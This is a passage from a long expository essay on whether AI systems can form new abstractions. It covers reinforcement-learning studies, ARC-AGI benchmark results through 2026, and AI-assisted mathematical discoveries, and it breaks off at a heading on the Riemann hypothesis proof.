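To check whether the original model had simply guessed its correct answers, Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest school mathematics questions it could solve. It had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 questions. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly "sharpens" a model, concentrating its answers on methods it already had. Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did enable it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

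Researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere drew a more optimistic conclusion from ProRL, a project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer and took steps to keep the model's answers varied. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL extended a model's abilities on puzzles drawn with letters on a grid, which it had done badly on before.

Wu and colleagues, who included several of ProRL's developers, later tested its published models with up to 16,384 tries per question. One model solved 48 questions that the original had never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. On a hard task about colouring networks, the ProRL model they tested was right 96 per cent of the time on the first try, compared with 12 per cent for the original, but both solved every problem within 2,048 tries. On another task, counting animals' legs, the trained model did better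 with one try but reached 30 per cent after 1,024, compared with 40 per cent for the original. The trained model kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle at the largest number of tries shown. So ProRL added some abilities, but fewer than it removed.

#### Why rare solutions disappear

In the most common training method, the model answers a problem several times and training compares the results. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its influence on the model is proportional to

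$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\sigma$ is the spread of the rewards (plus a tiny constant, to avoid dividing by zero). If every answer fails, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Zhou calculates that a solution with a probability of 0.2 per cent will be missing from a group of eight answers 98.4 per cent of the time. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the same parameters, and the rare solution may disappear before the training ever rewards it.

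Several 2026 studies suggest that this is a fault of particular methods, not of reinforcement learning in general. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) argues that common algorithms implicitly add a reward for concentrating on answers that are already likely, whether or not they are correct. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports sharpening when a model had first been trained on correct solutions to the same questions. Without that stage, reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@32.

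Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked only the problems that a model couldn't solve at the start. The model learned to solve some of them during ordinary reinforcement learning, even though overtraining on other problems can lower the overall pass@256 score. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had rarely or never solved, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's.

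In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher demonstrate solutions to 20 problems near the limit of a model's ability, then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model had learned. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points above the original models', while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that a few examples can considerably expand the range of problems a model can solve, but the new ideas came from the teacher.

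#### New combinations and new kinds of solution

Sun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model can acquire a new ability without a teacher. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for describing the factories. A model had to write its solutions in this language, so it couldn't have seen any in its training text. On one family of puzzles, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba found no complete solution in 128 tries.

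Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the model never earned a reward. The researchers then gave it partial credit for each test case that its program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. After the switch, the model succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time for about 450 training steps, then suddenly improved until it could solve the whole family of puzzles. Partial credit had broken a practically unreachable solution into smaller steps. Partial credit didn't work on a harder family, where the model never found a complete solution.

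Sun and colleagues also tested how far new skills transfer, using categories based on Boden's three kinds of creativity. They trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It could then combine skills it had practised separately, such as simulating a rotating box and a moving one. For some combinations, it solved 60 to 70 per cent of the problems, having solved almost none before. But it still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising that a special starting position makes the motion repeat perfectly.

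In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora also found that models learned to combine skills in new ways. Their models had to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers, and they learned to build expressions with structures that hadn't appeared in training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that this happens because reinforcement learning makes each small step more reliable, until the model can complete long chains of steps that it couldn't before.

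Reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities only within limits. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning widened the range of problems the models could solve when it used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could sometimes solve already, but not when it used problems they had mastered. The models also couldn't transfer their skills to another type of story if it made up only 0.1 per cent of the earlier training text, but 1 per cent was enough.

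Studies of models' internal activity have not settled whether reinforcement learning creates new reasoning abilities. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small model through 13 stages of reinforcement learning. They trained simple detectors to recognise reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, which worked about equally well at every stage. But the model's first-try score rose only from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, so there was little improvement to explain, and recognising mistakes is different from finding solutions. In contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were almost inactive early in training and became active later. The researchers conclude that training created these features, though it may have assembled them from simpler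 parts that already existed.

This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can produce new combinations of skills if the model gets rewards along the way, but that common methods mostly improve what the model already does. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so they can't show how much the largest training runs achieve.

### The version that survives

A narrower version of the argument holds. If a model has a negligible chance of proposing a necessary idea, and no available score measures partial progress towards it, adding a checker will not make the hybrid creative in practice, because the model would need too many attempts to produce the idea. The same is true of any method of generating ideas, including a human one.

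Goertzel's broader conclusion holds only if the probability is negligible for most deep new concepts and stays negligible as training improves. The failures on bouncing balls and planetary forces give this some support, but both involved small models. The machine-verified proofs of 2026 are evidence against it to the extent that they needed new ideas from the models and not just new combinations of known methods.

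A hybrid would most clearly refute this argument if it formed an important concept missing from its training text and then used it to solve several kinds of problem. Potapov's manoeuvre would be a suitable test if developers trained a model without any mention of it, reported the number of tries, and made sure nobody supplied the concept through hints or a carefully designed score. A smaller but still useful result would be a model that learned through reinforcement learning, with no teacher, to solve the kind of bouncing-ball problems on which Sun and colleagues' model stayed near zero.

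Confirming the broader conclusion is harder, because failed attempts can only put an upper limit on $p$. Wu and colleagues used at most 16,384 tries. If a model fails that many times in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its chance of success per try is below about one in 5,500. If the chance were just under that limit, a hybrid that made a million tries would find the idea about 180 times.

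## Learning unfamiliar rules from a few examples

The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known tests of whether a system can transfer structure to unfamiliar cases. François Chollet designed them in 2019 to measure how well people and machines work out a rule they have never seen.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Suppose two beginners know equally little about chess, and one reaches a certain standard after 100 games and the other after 10,000. The first is more intelligent by this definition, although they now play equally well. Chollet argues that being good at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because programmers can write a skill in by hand, or give a system so many examples that it hardly needs to generalise.

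ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run the tests, similarly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that efficiency matters because, with unlimited resources, even a program with no intelligence could solve any task by trying every possibility.

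To compare learners fairly, Chollet built the puzzles from "core knowledge", concepts nearly all people share, such as objects, counting, movement and sameness. Each puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can program the rules in advance. Each puzzle also comes with only a few examples, usually too few for ordinary training.

### A puzzle from examples to answer

The following puzzle is made up, but its rule comes from a real one. The grids are written the way language models usually receive them, with each digit standing for a colour and 0 for an empty cell.

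```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
2200      0000     1100      0000     0777
0000      0000     0000      0000     0000
0555  ->  0555     0066  ->  0066     8000  ->  ?
0000      0000     0000      0000     0000
3300      0000     4400      0000     0990
```

In the first example, two objects disappear and the third stays unchanged, so the rule must be about which objects to remove. The top and bottom objects disappear in both examples, so "remove the top and bottom objects" fits both. "Remove the smallest objects" fits the first example, where the two that disappear are smaller than the one that stays, but it would empty the grid in the second, where all three objects are the same size. Removing the top and bottom objects in the test removes the 7s and the 9s and leaves the 8.

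A stranger rule also fits both examples: sort the objects by size, put the lower digit first when sizes are equal, and remove the first two. In the test, this would remove the 8 and the 9s and leave the 7s. A person looking at colours would be unlikely to think of it, because colours have no numerical order, but a language model reading digits might.

### Scores from 2019 to December 2026

The first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained difficult for AI programs for about five years. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, report that a 2024 contest offered $600,000 for any program that solved more than 85 per cent of 100 private puzzles. The best entry reached about 54 per cent. People averaged 64 per cent on a somewhat easier public set. Soon afterwards, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored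 76 per cent at low reasoning effort and 88 per cent at high effort.

Chollet's team released ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. According to Case and Danger, the team removed every puzzle that brute force could solve, and most puzzles now combined two or more rules. Most people could still solve most of them, and the median attempt took 2.3 minutes. ARC Prize reports that NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, scored only 24 per cent, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle.

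ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player receives a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score depends on how many actions the player takes relative to a human baseline, and 100 per cent means completing every level in no more actions than the baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it.

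The best model scored 0.51 per cent when ARC-AGI-3 launched. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78 per cent in early July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent later that month, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 per cent with a "provider adapter", which also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in one run with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

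The table shows the leading models' scores as of December 2026. The standard-setup figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the rest from ARC Prize.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, adapter | ARC-AGI-3, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
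| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

ARC Prize tests commercial models on "semi-private" puzzles, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns could leak because they pass through the companies' systems. But leaks can't explain the results of the 2026 contest, where programs ran offline on fully private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen's winning program scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and three other teams scored above 85 per cent.

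By Chollet's definition, cost matters as well as the score. Astra's run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Most of that money was for their time. Astra therefore needs little experience of a game but a lot of computing power, so whether it learns efficiently depends on which of the two we measure.

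### Systems that write and revise programs

Some contest systems train a network on the puzzles during the test. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that learned from scratch in an hour and a half and solved 44 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles, but only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's.

Others have the model write each rule as a program and revise it until it reproduces every example. The system then runs the program on the test grid.

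The company Poetiq built such a system around OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and combined the results of several independent runs. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that the system reached 75 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for under $8 each. A year later, the system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 87.22 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard with a smaller open model running on four graphics processors without internet access. Several agents wrote and tested programs separately, and another inspected and revised their answers.

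Here the examples serve as the checker, but they can show only that a program fits them. In the puzzle above, the interpreter would reject "remove the smallest objects" after the second example. It would accept the rule about sizes and digits, because it gives the right output for both examples. To choose the better rule, the model needs a way to estimate which rules a person would find natural.

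In the games, the system can collect new evidence. Frieder's agents test an idea by trying a few actions at a time, and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. In Schema, a system by Zeng and colleagues, the model writes a game's rules as a program, compares the program's predictions with what happened, and uses the program to plan. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a setup that let it execute code. In one maze game, Astra wrote a program for finding routes, then others for combat and moving guards, and finally one to check its predictions against the screen.

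### How much the interpreter contributes

Beger and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They tested three models from 2025, with and without the ability to run Python code, on the 480 test puzzles of ConceptARC, a simpler collection in the same style. The table shows the share of correct answers at medium reasoning effort, with one attempt per puzzle.

| Model | Digits, no Python | Digits, Python | Images, no Python | Images, Python |
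|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

Python didn't help any of the models when they received the grids as digits. It helped o3 with images, mainly because o3 could use computer vision software to work out what was in them. So Python helped with perception more than with discovering rules. But Beger and colleagues didn't require the models to use Python to test each rule on the examples, so a system like Poetiq's might gain more.

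Zeng and colleagues report that Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from running code in the interpreter. Schema also gave the model an organised record of what had happened. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result.

Memory alone greatly raised scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between moves, and condensing older material instead of deleting it, tripled the score without any change to the model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup to keep comparisons between companies fair. It has since begun to publish both kinds of score. GPT-6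 Astra's rise from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent came from the same kind of memory, and ARC Prize let it run code only in the separate experiment.

According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs, which won the ARC-AGI-3 contest, found at an earlier stage that hand-made tools hurt its agent, and it credited its progress to better models and the ability to see images. The strongest current models can evidently discover the rules of these games without an outside interpreter, as long as they can remember what they have tried.

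### AlexNot, a program search without a neural network

Case and Danger took the opposite approach with AlexNot, a 2026 system that uses no language model or neural network. It searches for a short program that explains the examples, so that the program and a list of its mistakes together take as little space as possible:

$$\text{total length} = L(\text{program}) + L(\text{mistakes})$$

A good rule keeps the combined length of the program and its list of mistakes small. This total is large for a program that stores every output grid, which makes no mistakes but is very long, and for one that does nothing, which is short but leaves everything to the list of mistakes. AlexNot uses evolutionary search to find a good rule, with hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge guiding the search towards promising changes. It returns a range of plausible answers instead of only the best one, and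 people can read every step of its reasoning.

AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, close to the 12.6 per cent that earned third place in the 2025 contest, although the contest used private puzzles. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and cost $0.000035, more than 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC, the 2025 winner. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the combined system scored 31.53 per cent on the leaderboard of Kaggle, which hosts the contest. NVARC alone scored 24 per cent, but on the final private puzzles, so the difference doesn't measure exactly what AlexNot added.

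These scores are far below those of the best language models, and Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. But AlexNot shows that a program can work out some unfamiliar rules by searching through combinations of concepts that its programmers supplied. Its preference for short programs also depends on those concepts, because "Remove the top and bottom objects" is a short program only if the programming language already has words for "object", "top" and "bottom".

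### Right answers from the wrong rules

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 did far worse than people on the ConceptARC puzzles and concluded that a large gap in basic abstract reasoning remained. By 2025, o3 had passed the human average of 73 per cent. Mitchell's group, including Beger, then investigated whether the models solved the puzzles the way the designers intended.

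The researchers asked each model to state its rule along with its answer, and compared these rules with those that people had written in an earlier study. Team members sorted the rules into three classes: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit the examples. The made-up puzzle above is based on a real case in which Claude Sonnet 4 gave the intended rule about the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size and colour code, and o3's was to remove all the smallest ones.

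About 27 per cent of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people. The models' rules also mentioned cells, rows and numbers more often than people's rules, which mentioned objects and shapes. When the models received images, their scores understated their grasp of the rules instead of overstating it. For example, o3 stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2 per cent.

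This comparison is not quite fair to the models, because people saw colours while the models saw digits, which lend themselves to rules about numerical order. Nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. The team also could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules behind people's correct answers. A model's stated rule might not be the one it used, although the rule matched the model's answer in more than 90 per cent of the cases the team examined. The result is still good evidence that models, at least those of 2025, can answer correctly without using the intended abstraction.

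A better test is to have a model apply the same rule many times. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93 per cent of puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent.

If the model always understood a rule either completely or not at all, those two shares would be about equal. If it instead had an independent 63 per cent chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right in only $0.63^{10}$, or about 1 per cent, of puzzles. The actual result lies between these extremes, so the model seems either to learn some rules fully and others only in part, or to make mistakes when writing out the answer. An interpreter could prevent those mistakes, because a program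 applies its rule the same way every time, but it would not correct a rule that the model had only partly understood.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked for abstractions inside Qwen3.5-27B. They found that the model's internal activity tended to be more similar for puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than for puzzles with different ones. This held in 73.4 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. When they compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure fell by less than two percentage points. Broader concepts such as "inside and outside" organised the activity less strongly. They didn't change the activity to see whether the answers changed, so it is unclear whether the model uses this structure to solve the puzzles. The models they tested were also much weaker than GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

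### Altered alphabets

Researchers had a similar dispute about letter-string puzzles, the kind Copycat solved. According to Beger and colleagues, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched people on these puzzles. Hodel and West, and later Lewis and Mitchell, altered the puzzles in ways that made no difference to people and found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 performed poorly on the altered versions.

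One alteration shuffled the alphabet. Suppose the new alphabet begins x, p, d, m, k. If xpd changes to xpm, then pdm should change to pdk, because k follows m. The analogy is the same as in the ordinary alphabet, but a model can't rely on having seen "abc" and "abd" many times. The critics concluded that the models' success depended partly on familiar material.

Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet also requires the solver to count positions in a list, which language models of the time did badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it performed about as well as people. If this explanation is right, poor counting had hidden the model's ability to see the analogy. But people solved the altered puzzles without a computer, so the critics were right that the model on its own was less robust.

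In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" and, drawing on results like these, recommends studying it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals, which also can't simply tell us how they think. In the early 1900s, for example, a horse seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioners. Careful experiments exposed this by removing the cues, and shuffling the alphabet is meant to do the same for language models.

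In March 2026 Mitchell told Riley that she didn't think language models yet had the kind of world models, including the use of analogy, that people rely on to deal with new situations (Riley, 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). GPT-6 Astra's results six months later count against this, at least for small worlds. Astra finished unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people, which would be very hard without a fairly accurate model of how each game worked.

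### Why learning a rule is not the same as forming a concept

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence that language models can now transfer structure to unfamiliar cases. They weaken, but don't refute, Goertzel's 2025 claim that no system centred on a language model came remotely close to human-like generalisation. He meant generalisation to very different situations, whereas these games all have the same kind of screen, fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize says Astra's result is not proof of AGI, since the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

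A solver can pass all three tests without forming an important new concept. Chollet built the rules from ideas that people already share, so a solver only has to find the right combination. The designers also guarantee that a rule exists and decide what counts as success. Bombelli had no such help when he began to calculate with $\sqrt{-1}$, and could not know whether the work would lead anywhere.

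Astra's notes on the games come closest to an exception. It made up a compact notation for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves, and choosing what to record is part of forming an abstraction. But the symbols stand for familiar things such as lengths, positions and rotations. It would be more impressive if Astra devised an idea in one game that simplified many others.

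ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to launch in early 2027. Faisal reports that the benchmark will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. The scoring will be hard to design because a program can easily check an answer the designers already know, but an original idea may be one they did not expect.

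## New mathematics from language models and proof checkers

Open problems in mathematics partly avoid this difficulty. Nobody knows the answer in advance, but Lean can still check a proof that depends on an unexpected idea. Mathematicians can then compare the proof with earlier work to judge how much of it is new. This makes mathematics the strongest test of the claim that hybrids lack abstract creativity, but it also favours hybrids, because few other fields have a checker as exact as Lean.

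### Goertzel's forecast about research

Goertzel forecast in 2023 that no variation on transformers would reach PhD-level research reasoning. This forecast was wrong, because language models had reached that level in mathematics by May 2026.

At first, people had to check the models' proofs themselves. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu, an optimisation researcher at UCLA, worked with ChatGPT in October 2025 on a question from 1983. Yurii Nesterov had invented a fast method for finding the lowest point of a function, but nobody could prove that it always settles down instead of overshooting for ever. ChatGPT kept giving Ryu wrong proofs that contained useful correct steps, which he fed back before trying again. After about 12 hours over three days he had a proof of a simplified version, and a few days later he had the full result.

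First Proof, a challenge held in February 2026, required models to do more by themselves. Eleven mathematicians chose ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from papers they had written but not released, so no model could have read the proofs. Entrants had a week to prove them. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model seemed to prove five and Google DeepMind's Aletheia about six. Together, the two at least partly solved as many as eight. The best public models solved only two in the organisers' own tests, and outside groups that linked several models together added one more.

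The mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The models would overstate a published theorem they cited, or make a mistake deep in a long calculation. Goertzel's complaint about nonsense in long arguments is similar. The organisers found the answers hard to grade, and for the second round they planned to pay anonymous reviewers and run the models themselves.

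In May the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) reported in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that the model had produced a piece of PhD-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical contribution from him.

Goertzel's forecast was about reasoning, so its failure does not settle whether the systems are creative. A good doctoral thesis can consist of known techniques applied skillfully to a new case. In the same month, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that the systems were "still mostly rehashing techniques" from the literature.

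### Counterexamples in geometry and algebra

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if the unit is a distance that occurs in many directions. For example, if the unit is 5 grid spacings, a point far from the edge has 12 others at that distance, because $25 = 5^2 + 0^2 = 3^2 + 4^2$. Most mathematicians expected that no arrangement could do much better than such a grid, and they generally tried to prove it.

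In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this "unit distance conjecture" with ideas from algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argues that an expert in that subject looking for a counterexample would probably have found one, but that no such expert had a reason to look. Geometry and number theory are less remote from each other than they sound, since the success of the grid depends on which numbers are sums of two squares, but nobody had made the connection in the 80 years the problem had been open.

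The essay attributes the discovery to the model's breadth of knowledge and mentions no proof checker. It describes a different process for the Jacobian conjecture, which held that if a set of polynomials passes a simple test, another set can undo it. The model seems to have combined learned intuition with an extensive computer search for a counterexample. A quick calculation can test any proposed counterexample, so a checker could guide the search by rejecting candidates that fail. A model looking for the unit distance construction could not test a partial argument this way.

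### Ten old problems for under $2,000 each

On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems. Nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. One solution gave the first example of a "non-sofic" group, a system of symmetries that shuffles of finitely many objects cannot approximate. Another problem asked for the largest number of points $n$ such that every two can be joined by a line in one of $k$ colours without forming a triangle whose three sides have the same colour.

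One method is to split the points into two halves, use the first colour for every line between the halves, and repeat inside each half with the next colour. This works for $2^k$ points with $k$ colours. A better method splits the points into five groups, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, and uses two colours at each stage, one for lines along the pentagon's sides and one for lines along its diagonals. This works for $5^{k/2}$ points, so ten colours are enough for 3,125 points instead of 1,024. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the largest possible number of points grows like $c^k$ for some fixed $c$. OpenAI's model proved that it grows faster than $c^k$ for every $c$. Gowers, who had once worked on the problem, had not necessarily expected to see a solution in his lifetime.

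Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each problem, at the prices of an existing model. OpenAI released Lean versions of the results and a document in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from its unpublished reasoning. But Willison notes that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

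The Lean files verify the finished proofs, but they don't show whether Lean also rejected earlier attempts and so guided the model. The reconstruction is a poor substitute for the original reasoning because it was written afterwards and may leave out the false starts.

### 372 problems in October

OpenAI disclosed its failures more fully on 6 October, when it released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. The company described 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Almost all the results came from one agent working from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

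The model therefore fully solved about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of those it tried. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI paid about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution.

The narrower version of Goertzel's argument applies only when the model's chance of proposing the right idea is negligible. For these 234 problems, a single run evidently had a much higher chance than that of finding everything the proof needed. The chance may be negligible for some of the other 94 per cent, but failed runs cannot show which ones.

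Only 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the others and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal at the frontier of mathematics. So the model could often find a proof without a full formal check, but readers had more reason to trust the results that had been fully checked.

One of the solutions concerned Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. The question is whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. For example, $y^2 = x^3 - 2$ has the solution $x = 3$, $y = 5$. Since 1970 mathematicians have known that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. They hoped to extend the result by describing the whole numbers inside the fractions with a certain type of formula, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof succeeded partly by doing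 without such a description, which people had thought they needed. It relies instead on two other new results from the same release.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the 2026 results concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate, written $\mathrm{Li}(x)$, gives about 78,628. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the size of such errors to the function

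$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to complex values of $s$ for which the sum itself has no finite value, and ask where it equals zero. Apart from some well-understood cases, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis says that the real part is always exactly ½. If no zero has a real part above $\theta$, the number of primes below $x$, written $\pi(x)$, satisfies

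$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\,x^{\theta}\log x$$

for some constant $C$. A smaller $\theta$ gives a better guarantee, and ½ is the best possible.

#### Three months of progress

In August Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but produced a new partial result about the zeros of the zeta function. Scientific American judged in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

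OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that no zero has a real part above $\tfrac{7}{8}$. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. For $x = 10^{24}$, ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the new bound limits the error to about $10^{21}$, whereas the full hypothesis would limit it to about $10^{12}$. A Lean version confirmed the proof.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation covering primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Almost nobody had expected this. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that a week earlier the forecast on one site was still for a solution around 2035. When asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, Claude had answered 0.05 per cent.

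#### How people checked 17 million lines

Alpöge published a short note and a Lean proof of about 17 million lines. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI proof in Lean, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) recounts. The community that maintains Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, answered all four within a day. Its joint statement, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes these checks:

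1. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and they all obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

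The first and third checks guard against accepting a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem. The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them.

On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another draft, a 940-page manuscript on the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without using AI. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that readers using several AI models found problems in it within hours.

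#### Which ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude

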